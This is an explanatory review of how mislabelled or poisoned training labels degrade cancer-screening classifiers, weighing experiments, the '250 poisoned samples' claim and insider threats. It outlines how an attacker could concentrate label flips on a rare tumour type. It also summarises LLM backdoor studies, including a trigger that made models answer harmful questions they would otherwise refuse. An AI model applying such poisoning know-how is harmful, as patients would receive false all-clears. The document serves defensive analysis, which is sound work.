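The closest experiment to one-sided flipping used pulse recordings. In *Impact of Label Noise on the Learning Based Models*, Ding, Pereira and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to label 30-second recordings from a light sensor on the skin as good or bad quality. They had 78,872 recordings from intensive-care patients, 70% good and 30% bad, and flipped 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels in one class at a time. The test set had 2,683 recordings from 13 other patients. The bad recordings correspond roughly to cancers, because they are the rarer class and a missed one passes as acceptable.

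When 10% of the bad training recordings were labelled good, the team's two neural networks classified 97.1% and 97.9% of the test recordings correctly. When half were, accuracy fell to 87.3% and 89.4%. Labelling every test recording good would have given 69.6% accuracy. Even if every error with half mislabelled was a bad recording classified as good, the networks still identified at least 58% and 65% of the bad test recordings.

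At a flip rate of one half and a threshold of 0.5, the averaging formula predicts a classifier that flags nothing. Nakkiran and Bansal found with mislabelled cats that the share of new cases missed roughly equals the flip rate. If that pattern held here, the networks would miss about half of the bad recordings and score about 85%. The measured figures are much closer to this second prediction. This is not a fully fair test of the formula, because at a flip rate of exactly one half the scores of clear cases sit right on the threshold, and small random differences in training decide which side they fall on. Still, the damage looks gradual rather than sudden.

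Ding and colleagues also compared the two directions of flipping, but they claim more than their statistics support. Flipping 10,000 labels from bad to good lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points more than flipping 10,000 from good to bad. But 10,000 labels are 42% of the bad recordings and only 18% of the good ones, and they found no significant difference between the two directions in their own test. The comparison does show that a given number of wrong labels does more damage in a rarer class. Bad recordings made up about 30% of this dataset, and cancers are a far smaller share of a screening archive.

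Flipping labels also changed the networks' scores. After training on correct labels, the network that took the raw signal as input gave almost every recording with any disturbance a score near zero for good quality. After 10% of the "bad" labels were flipped to "good", many disturbed recordings scored much higher. The formulas for one-sided flipping predict this kind of shift, which makes a threshold chosen in advance unreliable even where accuracy has barely changed.

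Label errors in one class may also make a classifier worse at recognising others. Khanal, Hasan and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the impact of class-dependent label noise in medical image classification*, used two public sets of 28-by-28-pixel images, one of CT images of 11 organs and the other of nine kinds of stained tissue. They left the labels of one class intact, scrambled the labels of all the others among themselves, and repeated this at eight levels of corruption, with at least three runs at each.

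The organ whose labels were left intact kept its accuracy almost regardless of how many other labels were wrong. The left lung lost nothing even when every other label was wrong. Tissue types look much more alike, and accuracy on the intact type varied widely from run to run without a clear pattern. For smooth muscle, it even improved as the other labels got worse. Khanal and colleagues take this as support for their view that similar-looking classes affect one another during training. Breast masses also resemble one another, so mislabelling one tumour type might well change the classifier's accuracy on others, in either direction. The experiment doesn't show how large that effect would be, because its label errors went in every direction among the scrambled classes rather than specifically from disease to normal.

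Accuracy on the scrambled classes declined gradually until 80% of their labels were wrong, then collapsed. Khanal and colleagues attribute this resilience to the correctly labelled validation set they used to select the best version of each network. The number of classes probably matters as well. With ten scrambled organs, an error rate of 80% leaves 20% of a class's labels correct and spreads the rest over nine wrong labels, at about 9% each. The correct label is still the most common, and remains so until the error rate reaches 90%. With only two classes, "cancer" and "non-cancer", all the errors fall on a single wrong label, so the correct one stops being the most common at an error rate of 50%.

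### Why some experiments found almost no damage

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, reported what looks like the opposite of Jang and colleagues' result. When they trained networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with 100 randomly labelled examples added for each correctly labelled one, test accuracy stayed above 90%. They found similar robustness on two sets of photographs, though Karimi, Dou and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning with noisy labels*, note that the photographs had much lower noise levels. The robustness held for several patterns of labelling error, including errors that favoured easily confused classes.

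The arithmetic for the organs explains part of this result too. Each correctly labelled digit comes with 100 random labels, about ten of which are right by chance. That makes about 11 correct labels, against about ten for each of the nine wrong digits. The lead is small, but it consistently favours the correct digit, and a network can learn it with enough examples. In one-sided flipping, the wrong labels all fall in one class instead of spreading across several.

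A network also needs enough examples to tolerate wrong labels. Rolnick and colleagues say that training on such labels requires a significantly larger dataset. Famouri and colleagues cite MNIST experiments in which a network needed at least 2,000 clean labels to reach 90% accuracy when there were ten wrong labels for every clean one, and 10,000 when there were fifty. By comparison, the entire dataset for Zhou and colleagues' mammogram classifier included 366 women with cancer. Wei and colleagues also think label noise has a particularly strong effect when samples are small.

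Handwritten digits are also very easy to classify, because the images are only 28 by 28 pixels and hardly anyone disagrees about which digit is which. The X-rays in Jang and colleagues' study had over 1,300 times as many pixels even after shrinking, and the signs of disease can occupy a small part of the image. The evidence from harder problems is less reassuring. Karimi and colleagues describe work on face recognition in which a small dataset with clean labels produced a better network than a much larger one with many errors. They also report a finding that networks are highly sensitive to wrong labels concentrated among similar examples and less sensitive to errors spread across the training data. Mislabelling one type of tumour would produce highly concentrated errors.

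Simulated errors may also be unrealistically easy because random flips lack the human tendency to err on difficult cases. Famouri and colleagues describe a skin-lesion experiment in which Xue and colleagues tried to reproduce this tendency. Xue's team trained a network on part of the data, found the remaining images on which it did worst, and flipped their labels. Accuracy fell by 20% as the share of flipped labels rose. Wei and colleagues consider image-dependent errors the most convincing simulation, but found that researchers rarely use them.

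Finally, the measured harm depends on the test labels, because labels with the same kind of errors as the training data can hide it. *Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification* shows this with real errors instead of simulated ones. The study used 804 images of melanomas and harmless moles and trained networks on diagnoses from either dermatologists or biopsies. Networks trained and tested on the dermatologists' diagnoses reached 75.0% accuracy, slightly more than the 73.8% for networks trained and tested on biopsy results. But when the networks trained on dermatologists' diagnoses were tested against biopsy results, their accuracy dropped to 64.2%.

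Real errors don't always do so much harm. In *Unleashing the potential of digital pathology data*, software extracted labels from pathology reports and got at least one label wrong on 25% of the slides from one hospital and 15% from another. On those slides, a network trained on the software's labels was 81.7% accurate at the first hospital and 83.5% at the second, compared with 83.1% and 85.1% for a network trained on hand-assigned labels. The first network had evidently not just memorised the software's mistakes. Each slide could carry several labels, though, and a single mistake put it in the mislabelled group, so the proportion of individual labels that were wrong was probably lower than 25% and 15%.

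### Experiments from 2026

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) compared random label flipping with backdoors on handwritten digits and small images of clothing. It tested three older, simpler kinds of classifier rather than deep networks. With 20% of the digit labels wrong, accuracy fell from 90.1% to 83.0% for logistic regression, which draws a straight boundary between classes, but only from 94.8% to 94.0% for a random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees. The backdoors worked at least 96.7% of the time and usually barely changed accuracy on unaltered images.

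Khan and Abusaqer conclude that label flipping shows up in standard measures of performance while backdoors stay hidden. The flipping showed up because they chose examples at random from all ten classes and gave each a random wrong label, which spread the damage over everything the test measured. Overall accuracy can hide the damage when all the flips go from one rare class to one other class. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of vehicle sounds, 48 such flips left accuracy at 87.6% while the classifier classified 95.7% of trucks as cars.

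Large pretrained models have not removed the problem either. Li and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Small-Loss*, kept three pretrained image models fixed and trained only a small classifier on top of each, now a common approach in medical imaging. They tested several training methods designed to resist wrong labels. One of their two datasets contained eight kinds of skin lesion, with the most common 54 times as frequent as the rarest. When the errors favoured particular wrong answers, one method, Co-Teaching, recognised no cases in three of the rarer classes, although its overall accuracy was 68%. The methods that did best with evenly spread errors also tended to do worse than the others with one-sided errors, and this reversal was statistically significant. A method that has passed a test with random flips may therefore be the wrong choice for one-sided errors.

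No experiment on screening mammograms appears to have relabelled cancers as normal and counted how many new cancers the classifier then missed. Among the closest recent designs is the stress test in *GreenRFM* (2026), a paper presenting a model for reading radiology scans. The test flips confirmed findings in both directions at once and moves only uncertain findings one way, to "negative" in some runs and "positive" in others. The omission is odd because *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, describes lopsided errors as more common in cancer datasets than evenly spread ones.

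Research habits may partly explain this. According to a review by Wei and colleagues, studies usually measure the effect of label noise by accuracy, AUC or similar summary scores, none of which directly gives the number of missed cancers. They also advise researchers to keep the share of positive cases constant when injecting wrong labels, so that a change in class balance does not confound the result. This is sensible for studying noise in general, but flipping cancers to "non-cancer" necessarily lowers the share of positive cases, so a researcher who followed the advice would also have to label some non-cancers as cancer.

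## How few wrong labels could be enough?

Researchers disagree about whether the harm from poisoning depends on the proportion or the absolute number of corrupt training examples. A hospital network can protect its classifier by collecting more data if the proportion matters. But if the absolute number matters, 250 corrupted images are as harmful in an archive of a million as in one of ten thousand.

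In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2025) claim that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a medical AI system "regardless of dataset size", with success rates above 60%. Their paper opens with a hospital's radiology system that misses early lung cancers in patients from certain ethnic backgrounds because an insider added about 250 poisoned images to a training set of a million, a poisoning rate of 0.025%. If the claim also held for flipped labels, even a very large mammogram archive would be vulnerable.

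### Where the figure comes from

Abtahi and colleagues combined findings from 41 security studies published between 2019 and 2025 with their own judgement about how hospitals work, and built scenarios they describe as hypothetical. They ran no attacks, so the lung-cancer case illustrates their claim but is not evidence for it.

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues published a reviewed version, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in January 2026. It keeps both the range of 100 to 500 samples and the figure of 250 images in a million, and adds a confidence rating for each scenario. An attack on a hospital's X-ray classifier gets a "medium" rating, which means that the support comes from similar studies in related fields. For the most common type of image classifier, the evidence consists of laboratory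 tests on standard photograph collections and "some medical imaging datasets".

The support for images looks even weaker when the individual citations are checked. Abtahi and colleagues state that roughly 200 to 400 poisoned images are needed whether a network is trained on 10,000 images or a million, citing only *BadNets*. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated backdoors on handwritten digits and US street signs. Its attacker trains the entire network for a customer who has outsourced the job, and so controls far more than a few hundred images. For vision transformers, the only source in the main reference list is a paper from 2018, two years before that type of network was introduced.

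Abtahi and colleagues also cite *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) to support their argument against measuring attacks by percentage. But Schwarzschild and colleagues found the results of poisoning experiments "highly sensitive to variations in the testing setup" and warned that existing methods may not carry over to realistic settings. That is a reason to distrust any single number, including 250.

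Abtahi and colleagues also define success in a way that doesn't fit label flipping. Their rates give the percentage of trigger-containing inputs on which the model misbehaves, so they apply to backdoors, and plain label flipping has no trigger.

### The result on language models

The best evidence for a fixed number comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

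The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not. For the largest models, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The team measured how unpredictable the text became after the trigger and counted a rise of 50 points as a successful attack. By the end of training, the rise exceeded 200 points.

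Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that adapts an already trained model to a task. Here the trigger made a model answer harmful questions it would otherwise refuse. The attack worked about as often with 100,000 harmless examples as with 1,000.

These careful experiments show that a large amount of clean data need not dilute a backdoor, but their clean data hardly ever contradicted the poison. A rare trigger phrase appears almost nowhere except in the poisoned documents, so billions of words of ordinary text don't teach the model what should follow it. In the fine-tuning experiments, the clean examples closest to the poisoned ones were harmful questions without the trigger, which the model learned to refuse. The experiments always used equal numbers of these and the poisoned examples, and the hundredfold increase in clean data came from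 unrelated, harmless tasks.

Souly and colleagues say that they explored a narrow subset of backdoors, and that more complex behaviour might need more data. They also found that further training on clean text alone slowly weakened one of their backdoors, so clean data has some effect even in their experiments.

### A flipped cancer has competition

If an attacker adds a small white square to 250 tumour images and labels them "non-cancer", the classifier has no correctly labelled examples of a tumour with a square to learn from. Adding a million ordinary mammograms doesn't change that. If the attacker instead flips the labels of 250 spiky masses and leaves the images alone, every correctly labelled spiky mass in the archive pushes the cancer score for such masses back up, and the classifier has no square to distinguish the mislabelled images from the rest.

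Abtahi and colleagues explain why a fixed number of poisoned images could be enough by pointing out that training repeats them. Training typically goes through the data three to five times, so the network processes 250 poisoned images a total of 750 to 1,250 times, which they consider sufficient however much clean data there is. But training repeats the correctly labelled cancers just as often. If there are 4,750 of these, the network processes them a total of 14,250 to 23,750 times, and they still outnumber the flipped ones by 19 to 1.

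The flip rate among similar cancers is therefore a better guide than the number of flips or their share of the whole archive. The table applies the earlier formulas to two cases, each with 250 flips in a million images. The flips fall among 5,000 cancers that look alike in the first case and among the 300 cancers of a rare type in the second.

| | 5,000 similar cancers | 300 cancers of a rare type |
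|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | 0.025% | 0.025% |
| Flip rate within the group | 5% | 83% |
| Score of an unmistakable cancer | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| True probability needed at threshold 0.5 | 0.53 | Flags nothing |
| True probability needed at threshold 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| New cancers missed if the network memorises labels | About 5% | About 83% |
| Flips needed before it flags nothing at threshold 0.5 | 2,500 | 150 |

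The same 250 wrong labels do minor harm in the first case and severe harm in the second. The row on memorisation extends Nakkiran and Bansal's finding that, when some cats were mislabelled in training, the network missed roughly the same share of new cats.

If both groups belong to one archive of 5,300 cancers, and new patients have the two types in the same proportions, a memorising network misses about 4.7% of new cancers whichever type has the flipped labels. Flips on the common type cause it to miss cancer in a small share of women with that type, while flips on the rare type cause it to give most women with that type a false all-clear. With a threshold of 0.5, a network that averages over similar images still catches the clear cancers of the common type when the flips fall on that type, but misses every cancer of the rare type when they fall on the rare type.

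The insider in Abtahi and colleagues' scenario adds mislabelled images, which is a weaker attack than relabelling existing ones. If 250 mislabelled tumours are added to 300 correctly labelled ones, an unmistakable cancer still scores 0.55, just above the threshold. The attacker would need to add 300 to bring the score down to the threshold.

### When a larger archive helps

The same rule applies to a backdoor. Among images that contain the trigger, the flip rate is close to 100%, and collecting more images without the trigger doesn't change it. The number of poisoned examples still matters because a network needs to see a pattern enough times to learn it. For the gibberish backdoor, the minimum was somewhere between 100 and 250 documents. We can't infer from the language-model experiments what the minimum would be for a type of tumour on a mammogram.

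So a larger archive protects against plain flipping only if it adds correctly labelled cancers of the kind under attack. Doubling the number of healthy breasts would still leave 250 of the 300 rare cancers flipped, a rate of 83%. Abtahi and colleagues are right that the overall size of a dataset is poor reassurance. Many medical datasets are also small enough that the dispute doesn't matter. Zhou and colleagues had only 366 women with cancer in their mammogram study, so 250 flips would have mislabelled most of them.

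The lung-cancer scenario falls between a backdoor and plain flipping. The patients' ethnic background serves as the trigger, but unlike a planted mark, it is shared by patients whose images aren't poisoned, so each correctly labelled cancer from the same group weakens the attack. Whether 250 images would be enough depends on how many such cancers the million images contain, which Abtahi and colleagues don't specify. 250 is plausible for a small minority with a few hundred cancers in the archive, but far too low for a group with 5,000. The network would also have to recognise the group from the scan alone, though Abtahi and colleagues cite research in which medical imaging models could detect a patient's race.

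Rarity can also work against the attacker. The 83% in the table applies only if the network treats the rare tumours as a separate group, which it may never learn to do from 300 examples among a million images. If it groups them with the 5,000 common ones, the flip rate in the combined group is 4.7%, and the averaging formula predicts little harm. "Similar" here means similar to the network, and neither the attacker nor the hospital can judge that just by looking at the images.

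To settle the matter, a team could keep the number of flipped cancers at 250, train a series of classifiers with increasing numbers of correctly labelled cancers of the same type, and count how many cancers each one misses. Souly and colleagues did not run the equivalent experiment for text, because the examples most similar to the poisoned ones never outnumbered them.

### Choosing which labels to flip

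Random flips partly cancel out, so an attacker who chooses which labels to flip needs fewer. A crude way to choose is to concentrate the flips on one tumour type. Researchers have studied more refined methods, mostly on simpler classifiers than those used for mammograms.

An early example is *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011), by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov. A support vector machine is an older kind of classifier that draws a boundary between two classes, with the widest possible margin on either side. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025), Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues place this work among the attacks that try to make a classifier perform as badly as possible overall. They describe their own attacker as weaker than those in earlier work of this kind.

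Gupta and colleagues studied a narrower attack, which aims to make a classifier get one chosen example wrong, and asked how few training labels would have to change. Their classifiers are linear, meaning they multiply each feature of an example by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. Even for these classifiers, they proved that finding the exact minimum is NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large dataset. They therefore calculated upper bounds, which are numbers of changes that are enough by their definition but may not be the smallest possible.

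In the most striking example, relabelling two training images was enough to make the classifier read a handwritten 0 as a 4. Across 15 datasets of digits, letters, clothing, text and personal records, the average upper bound ranged from 1% to 31% of the training labels. None of the datasets contained medical images.

An attack that needs only two changed labels by Gupta and colleagues' definition may need far more to work reliably. They count a set of changes as enough if some linear classifier fits all the altered labels and gives the wrong answer the attacker wants, but the developer's training procedure may settle on a different classifier. When the team changed the labels and retrained, the attack often failed in the cases that had looked easiest. On the handwritten digits, where about 11 changes out of 1,404 labels were enough on average by this definition, the retrained classifier gave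 the wanted answer only 17% of the time. Across the five datasets where the average bound was about 4% or less, the success rate ranged from 17% to 55%. It was at least 93% on the eight datasets where the bound exceeded 12%.

In the same experiments, the team directly compared chosen and random flips. Using a set of census records, they started with the chosen flips, then added random ones until the total was two and then four times as large. The extra flips sharply reduced the classifier's general accuracy but did not make the mistake the attacker wanted any more likely.

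The attacker in this work needs to know that the classifier is linear, but not how the developer trains it. He must also have the training data and the example he wants misclassified. To make a mammogram classifier miss one woman's cancer, he would need her image before the hospital trains the system. Linear classifiers are relevant to medical practice because developers often train a simple final layer on top of a large pretrained image model. Five of the 15 datasets resemble this arrangement, with a pretrained language model supplying the features. On those, the average bound ranged from 3% to 21% of the labels, which would be hundreds or thousands of changes.

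In *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023), Jha and colleagues planted a backdoor by changing only the labels. Backdoor attacks normally add the trigger to some of the training images, but this one left the images unchanged. The method can work because training on any image adjusts the same weights. A carefully chosen set of wrong labels can move those weights roughly to where a conventional backdoor attack would have put them, so the finished classifier reacts to a trigger that was absent from its training images.

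This method combines label flipping with a backdoor, but it requires a lot of the attacker, who needs the training images to work out which labels to change and must later get the trigger into a patient's image. Jha and colleagues worked with everyday photographs, so we don't know whether the method would succeed on mammograms. We also can't assume that the number of flips it needs stays fixed as the archive grows. Unlike the poisoned documents in the language-model experiments, the relabelled images don't contain the trigger, and correct labels on similar images counteract each changed label.

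Targeting a tumour type requires much less expertise. Someone who can edit the labels and read a pathology report could single out the cancers of one type without knowing anything about the classifier.

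## How do cancers come to be labelled as normal, by accident or on purpose?

A mammogram alone cannot show for certain whether a woman has cancer, so developers label it using other records, such as a biopsy report, a cancer registry or a radiologist's opinion. With any of these sources, they can accidentally label a cancer as "non-cancer". This mistake tends to be more common than the reverse because a "cancer" label usually requires a document confirming the disease, whereas "non-cancer" often means only that there was no such document.

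### Biopsy reports and cancer registries

The usual proof of cancer is a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a tissue sample under a microscope. *A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography* (Park, Witowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from NYU Langone Health, a hospital network in New York, that takes its labels from pathology reports. The first version learned from 496,832 examinations, and 20 radiologists later used it when reading 40,603 screening mammograms at 18 sites.

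A breast gets the label "malignant" if a pathology report from the 120 days after the examination confirms cancer, and a separate label, "benign", if a report describes benign findings. A breast with neither label is treated as negative. The first training set held 938,289 breasts, counted once per examination, and 8,193 of them (0.9%) had the malignant label. At least 96% had no biopsy finding of either kind, so they were negative by default.

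A cancer can be labelled negative under this rule for several reasons. The needle may miss the tumour, or the pathologist may misread the sample. A woman may go to another hospital for her biopsy, and the report may never reach the developer. If a report names the wrong breast, the healthy one is labelled malignant and the one with the tumour is labelled negative.

A cancer registry, which gathers diagnoses from all the hospitals in an area, helps find cancers in women diagnosed elsewhere, but it is slow. *The detectability of breast cancer by screening mammography*, an Italian study, looked for cancers both at its own centre and in the local registry, but had to stop at 1991 because the registry had no data for 1992 yet. A developer who uses a registry to label recent mammograms will count women as cancer-free if their diagnoses haven't reached it.

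Published collections of mammograms have the same imbalance. Park and colleagues tested their system on seven of them and note that pathology had confirmed all the cancers. This is good evidence that the images labelled "cancer" come from women who had it, but it doesn't verify the "non-cancer" labels, whose accuracy depends on how long and how thoroughly someone followed the women afterwards.

### Cancers that appear after a normal result

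Every developer has to decide how long to wait for a diagnosis before calling a mammogram normal. A short wait will leave some cancers that were already visible labelled "non-cancer", while a long one will leave some images labelled "cancer" because of a tumour that had not yet formed.

The problem cases include interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screening examination and before the next one is due. Where women are screened every two years, there are between 8.4 and 21.1 interval cancers per 10,000 screenings, according to the Finnish study *Radiological features of screening-detected and interval breast cancers and subsequent survival*. Murphy, Hynam and colleagues (2021), in *Hindsight is a wonderful thing*, put the number in England at about 6,000 a year, compared with around 18,000 cancers detected by the screening programme.

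If an interval cancer was invisible at the time of screening, "non-cancer" is a fair description of the image, even though the woman later fell ill. The label does harm when the tumour was visible and the radiologist overlooked it or took it for something harmless. Radiologists review the earlier mammograms to find out how often this happens. The table gives the results of three such reviews. The first comes from *Tumour growth rate and invasive interval cancer characteristics*, the second from a survey of the field, *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers*, and the third from Murphy and colleagues' own screening unit.

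| Where | Interval cancers reviewed | Earlier mammogram looked normal or benign | Minimal or subtle signs | Suspicious, or judged missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 476 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Italy, 2001–06 | 130 | 55% | 24% | 22% |
| Taunton, England, 2020–21 | 78 | 69% | 31% | 0% |

Other reviews give different proportions. Murphy and colleagues cite 20% with detectable changes for England as a whole. In Wales, reviewers classed 17.7% of 692 interval cancers as missed. *Interval breast cancer characteristics before, during and after the transition* reports that in Dutch screening, 49% to 65% had nothing visible on the earlier mammogram, depending on whether the clinics used film or digital images.

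Much of this variation comes from differences in what counts as visible. In the UK study, 281 of the 476 cancers (59%) were visible on the earlier mammogram, but 139 of those 281 looked normal or benign. The results also depend on how the reviewers work. In the Italian review in the table, three radiologists read the mammograms mixed in with those of healthy women, without knowing which was which, and a cancer counted as missed only if more than one of them would have recalled the woman. In the older Italian study, the reviewer knew where the tumour had later appeared, which makes faint signs much easier to find.

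A 120-day rule catches very few of these cancers. In the UK study, 227 of the 281 visible ones were found more than a year after the screening, so the rule would have labelled all 227 mammograms negative. British women are screened every three years, whereas the NYU team expects women back after 11 to 13 months. Screening that often would have found many of these tumours sooner, but the first mammograms would still have been labelled negative, because a year is also well past the 120-day limit.

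We can roughly estimate the scale at NYU. The first training set included 376,339 screening examinations. At the rates for two-yearly screening, about 320 to 790 interval cancers would have followed. If between 20% and 59% of these were visible, roughly 60 to 470 visible cancers had a negative label. In the NYU test set, 6.5 breasts per 1,000 examinations had the malignant label. At that rate, the screening part of the training set would contain about 2,450 such breasts. The flip rate for screening examinations would then be about 2.5% to 16%.

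This estimate could be too high, because yearly screening leaves less time for interval cancers to appear and the rule catches those diagnosed in the first 120 days. It could also be too low, because it leaves out tumours, possibly many, that were found at the next screening but were already visible on the previous mammogram.

### Radiologists' opinions and software

Some datasets use the radiologist's own assessment as the label, at least for women who never had a biopsy. Zhou and colleagues relied on doctors' judgement to label the women without cancer in their mammogram study. US radiologists record the result of a screening mammogram on the BI-RADS scale, where 0 means the woman needs more tests, 1 means normal and 2 means a benign finding. Park and colleagues cite a finding that readers in US community practice miss one in eight breast cancers. If the reading is used as the label, those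 missed cancers enter the training set as normal.

Pathology labels repeat the radiologist's mistakes, because a woman whose mammogram is passed as normal doesn't usually have a biopsy that could contradict the reading. Park and colleagues describe a related study of 15,825 women in which their system picked out 1,647 mammograms that a first radiologist had passed as normal. A second radiologist read these, and 17 more cancers were found as a result. Without the second reading, most of those 17 mammograms would probably have become negative training examples, unless symptoms had brought the women back within 120 days.

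Software that extracts labels from written reports also introduces errors. For example, the programs behind the public chest X-ray collections labelled "no interval change" as "no finding". Even a correct record can produce a wrong training signal in a system that has to locate the tumour as well as recognise it. NYU asked 52 of its radiologists to draw boxes around tumours, but many images of confirmed cancers still had no box when training began. A detector trained on such an image learns to treat the whole picture, including the tumour, as background. Park and colleagues avoided this problem by using those images only to teach the system whether a breast contained cancer, not where it was.

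### Clean test labels and uncleaned training labels

Park and colleagues also recognised the problem with the 120-day rule, writing that a cancer diagnosed later was probably visible on the original mammogram. They removed doubtful examinations from the test set. They dropped a negative examination graded 1 or 2 by the radiologist if the woman had any further breast imaging within 11 months. They kept one graded 0 only if she had returned within six months and every examination in that period had been reassuring. Even these checks let through a tumour visible at one screening but found only at the next, a year later.

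They did not clean the training set because, they argued, networks tolerate some label noise. They cited Arpit and colleagues and Rolnick and colleagues in support, and added that regularisation techniques, which discourage a network from fitting individual examples too closely, limit the damage.

Neither study is very reassuring about overlooked cancers, because the labelling errors all go in the same direction, from cancer to normal. Many of these cancers also look alike because they are faint, so a network could learn to treat faint signs as normal.

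The decision is still easier to defend than the citations suggest. Radiologists overlook faint tumours more often than plain ones, which is roughly the situation in which Menon and colleagues proved that mislabelling preserves the ranking of images. NYU also chose its decision threshold from the scores of known cancers in the cleaned test set, instead of fixing it at 0.5, so a general fall in the scores would have done little harm. The system also performed well, with an AUC of 0.945 on that test set. We would need to train a second network on cleaned labels to know how many faint cancers the first one misses because of wrong labels.

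### False results at a Georgia hospital

Between January 2009 and April 2010, a technician at Perry Hospital in Georgia entered negative results for nearly 1,300 mammograms that no radiologist had read. When she pleaded guilty, Associated Press (2014) reported that ten of the mammograms were positive and that two of those patients had died, though it was unclear whether cancer was the cause. No AI was involved, but she deliberately recorded cancers as normal in a hospital's files, which is where the labels for a training set would come from.

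As far as we know, the technologist did not want to harm the patients. Her lawyer said she was overwhelmed and afraid of falling behind, according to AuntMinnie's *Ga. technologist gets jail time for entering false mammo records*. Authorities said she wanted to avoid the paperwork involved in a radiologist's review (Associated Press, 2014). She entered the results using doctors' logins, so the system attributed them to people authorized to make them.

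The falsification lasted about 14 months. Relias Media's *Hospital may face numerous lawsuits* reports that the hospital noticed an anomaly in patient records on 2 April 2010 and that the technician confessed three days later. AuntMinnie's *Ga. RT enters not guilty plea* says a quality-control check led to the discovery.

If a developer had built a training set from Perry's files before then, using the recorded results as labels, ten positive mammograms would have counted as normal. Labels from pathology reports might not have been any better. A woman with a negative result has no reason to come back for a biopsy, and without one within 120 days, the NYU rule would also have labelled her mammogram negative.

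### Who could change labels deliberately

An attacker can flip labels without access to the classifier. In their survey of poisoning risks in health care, Abtahi and colleagues concentrate on insiders who can alter data as part of their ordinary work but cannot reach the model's code or the computers that train it. They list radiology technicians, pathology staff, people who maintain patient records, data analysts and research coordinators. For a mammogram classifier, the analyst who assembles the training set may be the best placed to flip labels, because he or she handles all of them, while a technician or pathologist usually handles one patient at a time.

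Other people get access when the labelling or the data leaves the hospital. NYU had its own radiologists draw the boxes, but a developer who hires an annotation firm gives the firm's staff similar power over the labels. The maintainer of a shared dataset can change it for every future user. Some of the collections that Park and colleagues used are free to download. Others require the owners' permission, which limits who sees the images but involves no check of the labels. The original research group no longer maintains INbreast, one of these collections, though its creators still help people obtain it. Users of an old dataset like this may have no authoritative copy to compare theirs with.

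The damage spreads further if a company trains one model for many customers. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that a compromised supplier of medical models could affect 50 to 200 institutions, but they base this on a hypothetical scenario. A dishonest hospital in a shared training scheme poses a different problem because the other members never see its images.

Outside intruders are also a realistic concern. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) reports that attacks on health care have reached unprecedented levels, that radiology departments are particularly vulnerable, and that two American professional bodies have issued new security guidelines in response. Ransomware attackers mostly want to lock or steal files, but an intruder with that much access might also be able to change a diagnosis or add false images.

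Fake images added to a training set could be hard to spot. Reuters' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists* describes a study in which 17 radiologists reviewed 264 X-rays, half of them made by AI. When the radiologists did not know the purpose of the study, only 41% identified the fakes unprompted. Once they knew that fakes were present, they told real from fake with 75% accuracy on average. Mickael Tordjman, who led the study, warned that hackers could add synthetic images to a hospital's network to manipulate diagnoses. A fabricated tumour with a "normal" report could also end up in a training set, though an attacker can flip the labels on real images without adding any fakes.

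The motives researchers have proposed are more speculative than the means of access. Abtahi and colleagues suggest a wish to harm a particular group of patients, sabotage of an institution, an advantage over a rival, ideology and personal gain. An attacker with any of these motives would have to wait, because flipped labels have no effect until someone trains a classifier on them and puts it into use. Even then, the attacker may not be able to tell whether the plan worked. A ransom could pay off sooner. In a talk reported by MedicalExpo, Renato Cuocolo imagined a new kind of ransomware, where criminals corrupt a few images in an archive and charge the hospital to learn which ones it can trust. They would have to announce the corruption to get paid, so the hospital would at least know to stop training on the archive.

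None of these motives quite fits the Perry technician, who seems mainly to have wanted to get through her work. Her case also shows that a log of who changed what is useful only if people can't use each other's accounts. It would help more to separate the roles, so that the person who stores an image cannot also sign off its result, and to require a second person's approval for any change to a label in a training set. These measures would also catch some honest mistakes.

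### Would the people who curate the data notice?

Some experts doubt that poisoning is much of a threat to medical systems. In The Economist's *It doesn’t take much to make machine-learning algorithms go awry* (2023), Alina Oprea, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who co-wrote the NIST taxonomy of attacks, said that safety-critical systems usually learn from closed datasets curated and labelled by people, where poisoned data would not go unnoticed.

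The first half of this objection is right, because the web attacks that prompted the mammogram example would fail against a closed archive. Only insiders and people who break in could poison it, and they are far fewer than the people who can put a picture on the web.

The second half depends on people looking at the data closely enough to notice a wrong label, and the NYU practice shows that they may not. A rule assigned the labels to nearly a million breasts. Radiologists studied individual images, but only to mark lesions that a biopsy had already sampled, which would not have included a cancer with a negative label. People therefore mostly checked images labelled "cancer", not those labelled "non-cancer", where the errors that matter here are found. Park and colleagues also knew that the training set probably contained wrong labels and chose to leave them in.

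NYU is a single example and doesn't refute Oprea, who was speaking about what is usual. Leaving known accidental errors in place is also different from overlooking an attack. If half of the 8,193 malignant labels had vanished, someone would surely have asked why. The loss of 250, or 3%, would be much easier to miss, particularly if they belonged to one rare tumour type. Her objection is stronger for small research datasets. A doctor could check every case by hand in Zhou and colleagues' study, which had 366 cancer patients, but reading through a large archive is impractical.

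### Has it ever happened?

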